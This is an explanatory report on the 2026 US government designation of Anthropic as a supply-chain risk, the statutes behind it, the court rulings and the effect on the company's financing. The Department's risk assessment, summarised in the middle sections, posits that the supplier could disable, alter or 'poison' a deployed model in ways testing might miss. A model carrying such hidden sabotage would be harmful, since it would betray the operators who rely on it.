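# US government action against frontier AI developers and its effect on their access to capital

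## The disputes of 2026 and how frontier developers are financed

In 2026 the United States government acted twice against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In February and March the Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that an adversary could use a supplier's product to harm government systems, and excluded it from defence work. In June the government turned to export-control law, and Anthropic withdrew two of its newest models. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, under an executive order of September 2025.)

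Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google can pay for its models with profits from its older businesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no such businesses and have relied on investors. Government action against either company may therefore also affect how easily that company or its rivals can raise money.

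### Why developers need outside money

Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the industry's term for the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run large AI models. The best figures come from the company's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.33 billion, about twice its revenue of $1.16 billion.

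Less than half of that spending goes to serving customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion for the half-year and estimated that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A model earns nothing until it is released, so someone has to fund its training first.

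The developer must also reserve compute long before it knows how much customers will want, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains. Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to pay depend on what they count. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters found at least $518 billion over a decade in an earlier, confidential prospectus, and Anthropic would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity. The New York Times put the total at up to $807 billion, but The Indian Express notes that some of those agreements are conditional. Anthropic redacted its own total from the public filing.

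Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

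Anthropic is not short of cash now. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. But the cash on hand would cover only about fifteen months of the five largest deals at their full average cost. Its need for outside money therefore depends on whether its revenue grows fast enough to meet its existing commitments.

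### Who supplies it, and what access to capital means

The first investors are usually venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies. As the sums grow, larger investors join them, including sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

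Cloud and chip companies also fund developers, often ones that are their customers. In April 2026, Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion of new equity in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, compete with it, sell it computing power and resell Claude. Much of Amazon's investment will return to it as payment for compute, and Anthropic would lose both a funder and a supplier if the two companies split.

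Developers also raise money from lenders. Anthropic has borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. These notes and similar instruments account for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic did not spend the money. The last source is public shareholders, who can invest once a company lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic planned to list in November 2026, while OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027.

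Access to capital means how much money investors are willing to supply to a company, at what price, on what terms and how quickly.

Existing owners pay for a share sale by giving up part of the company, much as a borrower pays interest on a loan. If the company raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, counting the new money, they give up 6.7% of it. At half that valuation, they would give up 13.5% for the same sum. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If government action made investors doubt that the company would reach that revenue, they might still invest, but they would want more shares for their money.

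Terms are the conditions attached to the funding. Amazon's $25 billion, for instance, included only $5 billion up front, and the rest depends on milestones. Speed matters because developers have to secure compute well before they need it. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and a developer that waits for funding may lose the chips to a competitor. A government action can affect any of these without affecting the others. A company might raise all the money it sought, but at a lower valuation or six months late because of the dispute.

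### The contract dispute

In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling limits what the government may spend but does not commit it to spending anything. Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. Even the full $200 million would have equalled only about 1% of what the company earned in the first half of 2026.

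The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic was already an established supplier when the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved.

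In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

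Anthropic's chief executive published the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, at massive scale. A clause permitting any lawful use would allow this. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might be critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to run them and that the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research on the problem.

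The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request "simple, commonsense" and said that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. The Department also said that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons, according to The Washington Times (2026). On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on the armed forces, and a supplier should not add its own.

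Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later gave the court examples of what worried him. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Department before the end of February that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's worry is still reasonable, because "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary and officers may not have time to settle its meaning with a supplier during an operation.

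The two positions were close in one respect. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department that week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, DW reported. Altman added that the Department already reflected both principles in law and policy. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. The remaining disagreement was over whether a supplier could hold the Department to a limit stricter than the law.

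Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he said, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei replied in his statement that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

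Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Department and others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

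A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and directed the Department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban threatened far more than a $200 million contract. For example, Google, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute, held an award from the same Pentagon office. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban.

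The talks still continued for a few days. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The same day Anthropic received two letters, dated 3 March, that designated it under separate statutes. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), which gives the Department its own power to exclude suppliers. The other was 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (section 4713), which provides a similar power that federal agencies share.

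The June dispute was about cybersecurity. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide for 18 days. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) immediately drew the lesson for investors that the government could shut the company down.

### Timeline

The court dates below come mainly from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, law-firm summaries on Mondaq, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that heard the challenge under section 4713.

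| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 July 2025 | The Department announces awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Autumn 2025 | Talks begin on putting Claude on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in the Department's AI contracts |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February 2026 | Amodei publicly refuses |
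| 27 February 2026 | Trump and Hegseth post their directives against Anthropic |
| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic receives the two designation letters |
| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March 2026 | The California court suspends the directives and the section 3252 designation |
| 3 April 2026 | The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announces that it is restoring Anthropic's products |
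| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity |
| 8 April 2026 | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 19 May 2026 | The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument |
| June 2026 | Anthropic discloses that it has filed a confidential draft S-1 |
| June 2026 | The government applies export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
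| 27 August 2026 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its S-1 |
| 16 November 2026 | The rehearing request is still pending, in the week for which Anthropic had planned its listing |

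## Exclusion from federal purchasing as a supply-chain risk

An agency that wants to shut a company out of federal contracts normally has to debar it, and federal purchasing rules entitle the company to notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 and section 4713, the laws behind the two letters of March 2026, give the government a faster way to exclude a company. Congress wrote these powers specifically to guard against tampering with the equipment or software the government relies on.

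### Section 3252, the Defense Department's own power

Congress created this power in 2010. The Senate committee explained in its report on the bill that a globalised information technology industry had left the Department's networks open to attack, a passage the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August order. In its 2012 instructions, the Department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

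The law appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use it. It covers only purchases for national security systems, meaning computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence work, commanding forces or operating weapons. The purchase must also carry a supply-chain requirement, such as a contract clause or a criterion for judging bids.

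Within those purchases, a secretary may exclude a supplier that fails a qualification standard meant to reduce supply-chain risk, or one that rates too poorly on that risk when officials compare bids. The secretary may also refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or direct the contractor to exclude it. The power over subcontracts matters a great deal for Anthropic because the Department has mostly used Claude through other companies' platforms.

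Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials or other relevant officials. He must then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion because it will lower the supply-chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Finally, he must notify the congressional defence committees, and the intelligence committees too if the system belongs to an intelligence programme. The notice must summarise the risk assessment and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

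These requirements used to be stricter. Until December 2024 the secretary needed a joint recommendation from the under secretary for acquisition and the Department's chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced both with the duty to consult. It also repealed a rule against delegating the decision to junior officials. The Department has not updated its own regulations, which still require the joint recommendation and the risk assessment.

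Section 3252 gives a supplier no right to be warned or to reply. The secretary may keep his reasons secret if he finds in writing that revealing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. If he does, the supplier cannot file a bid protest, the usual way to challenge an agency's choice of contractor, in court or before Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The law does not assign other challenges to any particular court. The Department did not keep its reasons secret in Anthropic's case, and Anthropic brought an ordinary lawsuit in California.

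### Section 4713, the power that agencies share

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). *Title 41—Public Contracts § 4713* allows the head of any executive agency, including the Secretary of Defense, to use it. It also covers much more than section 3252. It applies to information technology in general, "including cloud computing services of all types", to telecommunications, and to any product or service with information technology embedded in it. If the Department bought Claude for routine office work on an unclassified network, the purchase would normally fall under section 4713 but not section 3252.

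The agency's powers over bids and subcontracts are nearly the same as under section 3252. The agency can also find that a company is not a "responsible source", meaning that it fails the general test of fitness to hold federal contracts.

In return for this wider reach, Congress gave suppliers more protection. The procedure normally runs as follows:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, after reviewing any risk assessment that the government's information-sharing agency has made available. They must find a "significant" supply-chain risk.
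2. The agency notifies the supplier in confidence and gives it as much of the reasoning as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier has 30 days to send evidence and arguments against the recommendation.
3. The agency head considers the reply and consults the agency's chief information security officer. He then makes the same findings on necessity and milder measures that section 3252 requires, and specifies which purchase or class of purchases the decision covers.
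4. The agency sends Congress the joint recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment and a discussion of the milder measures it considered.

An agency head who finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action can postpone the notices to the supplier and to Congress. The agency head can make the determination without hearing from the supplier, and then has 60 days to act on it. As soon as practicable afterwards, the agency head must notify the supplier, promptly consider its reply and change the determination if the reply warrants it. Congress must be notified of each exclusion within seven days.

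A supplier can challenge an exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, and must do so within 60 days of learning of it. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, the court can overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record. The government may show the court classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

Section 4713 also forbids an agency to exclude a company solely because it has foreign owners, and it requires a yearly review of every determination. The power was due to lapse after five years, but in December 2022 Congress extended it to the end of 2033. Congress had not amended the section again by 11 August 2026, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* updated that day.

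| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Purchases covered | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology and telecommunications generally |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Recommendation and risk assessment | The statute requires only consultation; Department regulations add a joint recommendation and an intelligence assessment | Joint recommendation by two senior officials, including a review of any available risk assessment |
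| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same, plus the purchases affected |
| Notice to the supplier | None required | 30 days to respond before the decision |
| Urgent cases | No special procedure | The agency may decide first and hear the supplier afterwards |
| Notice to Congress | Before the exclusion, with a discussion of milder measures | The same, plus the joint recommendation; may come later in urgent cases |
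| Court | None specified; no bid protest if the secretary keeps his reasons secret | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Expiry | None | 31 December 2033 |

### Who can be a supply-chain risk

The two laws also define the risk differently. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 defines it as the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise ..." the technology an agency buys.

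The most important difference is that section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and section 4713 to "any person". Section 3252 does not define "adversary", but an official who uses it has to identify one. That is easy if the supplier answers to a hostile government and much harder if it is an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance, as Anthropic was. An official using section 4713 does not have to identify an adversary, because a domestic supplier is plainly a "person".

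The two definitions also use different verbs. Section 4713 covers taking data out of a system, and its "manipulate" is arguably milder than the other definition's "subvert", since a company can manipulate its product without meaning to harm the customer. But neither definition mentions a supplier that openly refuses a contract term, so the Department had to argue that Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations made later interference with its models more likely.

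### Government-wide exclusion orders

An agency that uses section 4713 decides only about its own purchases. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts § 1323*, FASCSA also lets the government issue exclusion orders that bind many agencies at once, and removal orders that require them to take out products they already use.

Exclusion orders begin with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency committee chaired by an official from the White House budget office. The council recommends an order and gives the supplier 30 days to object. Three officials then decide, each for a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense can issue one for the Defense Department and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies and the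 systems that hold their most tightly restricted information. An exclusion covers the whole government only if all three issue orders.

The first public FASCSA order named Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the Director of National Intelligence issued it for an indefinite period and only for intelligence contracts and restricted intelligence systems. The order took effect on 11 July 2025 but did not appear on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, until September. Morgan Lewis dates its publication to 18 September, while Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) gives 15 September.

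Contractors must check the website for new FASC orders at least every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*. The first order bars them from supplying Acronis products under new or modified contracts to the agencies it covers or to any other agency that has adopted it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The Department instead used section 4713 against Anthropic. That designation covered only the Department's own purchases, so other agencies could still buy Claude.

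### How the Department designated Anthropic

Hegseth posted his instruction to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk on Friday 27 February, before the procedure had begun. Officials completed the paperwork on the following Monday and Tuesday. The only document in the file that predated the post was a preliminary report on the company, which an outside vendor had prepared the day before.

On 2 March Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that because nobody can fully inspect how a model works, the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic says it cannot access a model once the Department has installed it.

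Michael also explained why the risk had become unacceptable even though the Department had used Claude since 2024. He said the risk grew in steps as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for a say in operational decisions, then turned "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation. These steps all concern the company's behaviour, not a flaw found in Claude, so his case depends on how well a dispute over terms can predict sabotage.

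Michael was an unusual choice to assess the risk. The Department's regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering and also the chief negotiator. He told the court that his office had taken over assessing AI suppliers after reorganisations in 2025.

On 3 March the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation and attached Michael's memo. Hegseth signed the determination the same day and sent six identical notices to congressional committees. He stated in them that no milder measure was reasonably available, but he did not discuss any. One obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move to another supplier. Government lawyers later argued that this would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work,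 but Judge Lin could not find that argument in Michael's memo.

Hegseth sent the section 3252 letter at 8:48 p.m. Eastern time on 4 March, according to Anthropic's complaint, as excerpted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. He declared that using Anthropic's products in national security systems presented a supply-chain risk, and repeated the two findings required by the statute, that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic had 30 days to request reconsideration, but it did not see the determination or its supporting documents until after it had sued.

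The section 4713 notice arrived at the same time. Its findings, as quoted in Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), were almost identical but concerned the Department's "covered procurements" rather than its national security systems. The notice applied to all current and future Anthropic products and services within the law's scope, including those other companies supplied as part of their own work. It was to last until Hegseth changed or ended it in writing.

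The notice took effect immediately, which section 4713 allows only in urgent cases. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had 30 days to object first. The Department therefore still had to review the company's objections promptly after the designation.

By using both laws, the Department covered far more of its purchasing than it could have with either alone. Section 3252 has the simpler procedure but applies only to national security systems, while Section 4713 extends to most of the other technology the Department buys. Anthropic also had to challenge the designations in two courts at once, and a victory in one would leave the other designation in place.

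### The six-month transition

Hegseth's post required Anthropic to keep providing its services to the Department for up to six months. On 5 March, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

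Neither statute provides for a transition period, but there was a practical reason for one. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the Department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems, so removing it immediately would have left users of those systems without a frontier model. But the delay also meant that the Department would rely for months on a supplier it had just called an unacceptable threat to national security.

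The instruction to remove Claude also went further than the designation. Sections 3252 and 4713 deal with choosing suppliers and subcontractors, not with software already in use. The Department hardly needed either law to remove Claude from its national security systems, since nobody disputed that it could do so under its ordinary purchasing powers.

### What contractors had to do

The ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" in Hegseth's post is broader than the two statutes allow. They let the Department keep Anthropic out of a subcontract "under the contract" in question, which covers the contractor's work for the Department but not its work for other customers.

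The day after the letters arrived, Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War". He wrote that section 3252 was narrow because it existed to protect the government, not to punish a supplier. He had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but the text of the law supports him. In court, the government similarly described the section 3252 designation as excluding Anthropic from purchases that involve national security systems.

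A hypothetical software company uses Claude in three products. It supplies the Department with a tool for analysing intelligence and with a website for ordering office supplies, and it sells sales-forecasting software to supermarkets. Its marketing staff also use Claude to draft advertisements.

The intelligence tool is part of a national security system, so the Department can use section 3252 to make the company remove Claude from it. The ordering website is not part of such a system, but it is information technology that the Department buys, so section 4713 can apply to it if the contract or the bidding process includes a supply-chain requirement. The supermarket software and the advertisements are unrelated to any defence contract, so the company can keep using Claude for both.

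To keep its defence work under the terms of Hegseth's post, the company would have had to stop using Claude everywhere. It could not have sold its own software to Anthropic either, since that is also commercial activity.

The rules are harder to apply if the company's programmers use Claude to write code for the intelligence tool, but the finished tool does not contain Claude. Under the Department's regulations for section 3252, equipment that a contractor uses is covered only if the contract requires it, or requires significant use of it in doing the work. Equipment acquired "incidental to a contract" is exempt, and a general coding assistant probably qualifies. Section 4713 is less clear, because it covers products and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology.

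Contractors' trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. In a memo of 5 March, the chief information officer applied the prohibition to all contracts with defence companies and told officials to write it into current and future ones, which suggested that contractors should be cautious.

The broader ban in Hegseth's post also mattered. Government lawyers argued that nobody should have read the post literally, since Hegseth obviously lacked the power to issue such an order. But at a March hearing they would not agree to an injunction against it, and said the Department "will take action as needed". Meanwhile, several law firms were suggesting that defence contractors reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

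A contractor had good reason to follow that advice. The Department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and Judge Lin observed that it could enforce the ban by quietly giving future contracts to someone else. A company that lost a contract this way might never learn why. For a business that depends on defence work, dropping Claude could be the safer choice even if its lawyers were sure the ban was invalid.

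### The President's order to stop using Anthropic's products

President Trump's post of 27 February was a separate order to the agencies themselves. He also ruled out ever doing business with Anthropic again, and he cited no law. Section 3252 could not have supported such a broad order because it applies only to the Department's own purchases. Under section 4713, each agency head would have had to make a separate determination, and a government-wide FASCSA order would have needed the council's recommendation and the signatures of three officials.

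Many agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for offering AI tools to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day. State Department officials received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]". That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude.

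More agencies followed the next week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and its staff had lost access by the end of the week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude until further guidance, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used the company's models.

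Judge Lin later found that some of the agencies Anthropic had sued had taken no relevant action and that others had taken only interim measures. None of the internal messages she quoted mentions a risk assessment by the agency itself, and several officials gave the President's instruction as their only reason for acting.

The injunction of 26 March suspended the President's order and Hegseth's but did not require any agency to buy from Anthropic. In April, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, whose section 4713 designation of Anthropic was still in force.

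## What the courts decided about the Anthropic designations

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin struck down one of the two designations, made under section 3252, along with the orders that President Trump and Hegseth had posted online. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, made under section 4713, by two votes to one, so the Defense Department can still exclude Anthropic from its purchases.

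Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. On 9 March, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 notice and sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation, the two posts, and the steps other agencies had taken to comply.

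### The March injunction in California

Anthropic first asked Judge Lin for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a government action while the court decides the case. It had to show that it would probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. On 26 March she found that it had shown both. She wrote that if the Department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and she called the measures it took instead "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* also reported that Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained "dozens of factual errors".

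Lin (2026) wrote that the injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the posts. It did not require the Department to use Claude, and the Department could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. She delayed the order by seven days. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

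### What Anthropic could do to Claude

By the summer, both sides agreed that Judge Lin could decide the whole case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the 30 July hearing for the legal website Lawfare. Lin did so by summary judgment, a final ruling without trial when the material facts are not in dispute. Lin, who sits on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

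Much of the order depends on whether Anthropic can interfere with Claude once the Department has installed it. Michael's risk assessment rested largely on the fear that the company might do so during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a sworn declaration that it cannot. He said Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down an installed model, or see what users type. It also cannot update the model as a software company would. It has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

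The government offered no evidence against this account, and its position changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration addressed only the risk from new versions. By the summary judgment hearing, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model in ways that testing would miss.

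Judge Lin accepted that a supplier could try this, but many suppliers of defence software could do the same. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic stood out only because the Department no longer trusted it, so the case came to depend on the reason for that distrust.

### Retaliation for speech

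The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

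The government argued first that no speech was involved, because Anthropic had only taken a position in a contract negotiation. Judge Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued publicly about how far the government should use frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a contract prompts the argument. She cited *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated pay talks between a state and a public-sector union the same way. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. Thirty-eight people working in AI had told her in a brief that the measures were chilling professional debate about the technology's risks.

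She relied mainly on what the officials had written as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the same post that ordered the designation. Michael had listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. Hegseth also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had begun the formal procedure. She thought this made little sense unless he wanted to make an example of the company.

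The government's strongest argument was that Amodei had campaigned publicly for AI safety for years, yet officials acted only when he refused their contract terms. They said they would have seen the same risk if he had refused in silence. But Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years while the Department praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Judge Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the newspapers. The private talks stayed cordial and continued after the designation. She concluded that officials had been negotiating a contract privately while punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

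Her reasoning is less persuasive on whether Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting the Department's terms. The government had told her that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have helped. But Hegseth had said at the meeting of 24 February that he would designate the company if it did not accept them, which suggests that the refusal mattered a great deal.

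The government also asked for a more lenient test, the *Pickering* framework, under which courts weigh the free speech of public employees and contractors against the government's needs as an employer or customer. Judge Lin held that it did not apply because Hegseth had not just ended a contract, as a customer can, but had tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which only a government would attempt. She also held that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test, because the measures went far beyond what any risk of Anthropic tampering with its models called for, reaching agencies with no role in national security and companies' private business.

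At the hearing, Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, a question she thought the Constitution had already settled. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Notice and the chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means the government must warn a person and hear their side before taking away something the law protects. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company has a protected interest if the government damages its reputation and also removes a legal right. Reputational damage alone is not enough. The Department had labelled Anthropic a danger to national security, and Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work.

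Judge Lin drew heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Department had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some contracts. The D.C. Circuit held that officials must first notify a company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing, unless they can show a specific need for speed.

She found no such need in Anthropic's case. The Department decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have refused new versions while it heard the company's objections. Secrecy was no obstacle either, since the government later put the entire record on the court's public docket. A reply might also have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it cannot access installed models.

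The government pointed out that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Judge Lin accepted that a later hearing can be enough in a real emergency, such as when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. She also acknowledged that section 3252 will often operate without warning, since most of its intended targets are foreign and have no due process rights. Anthropic, by contrast, is an American company with substantial federal business.

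### The limits of section 3252

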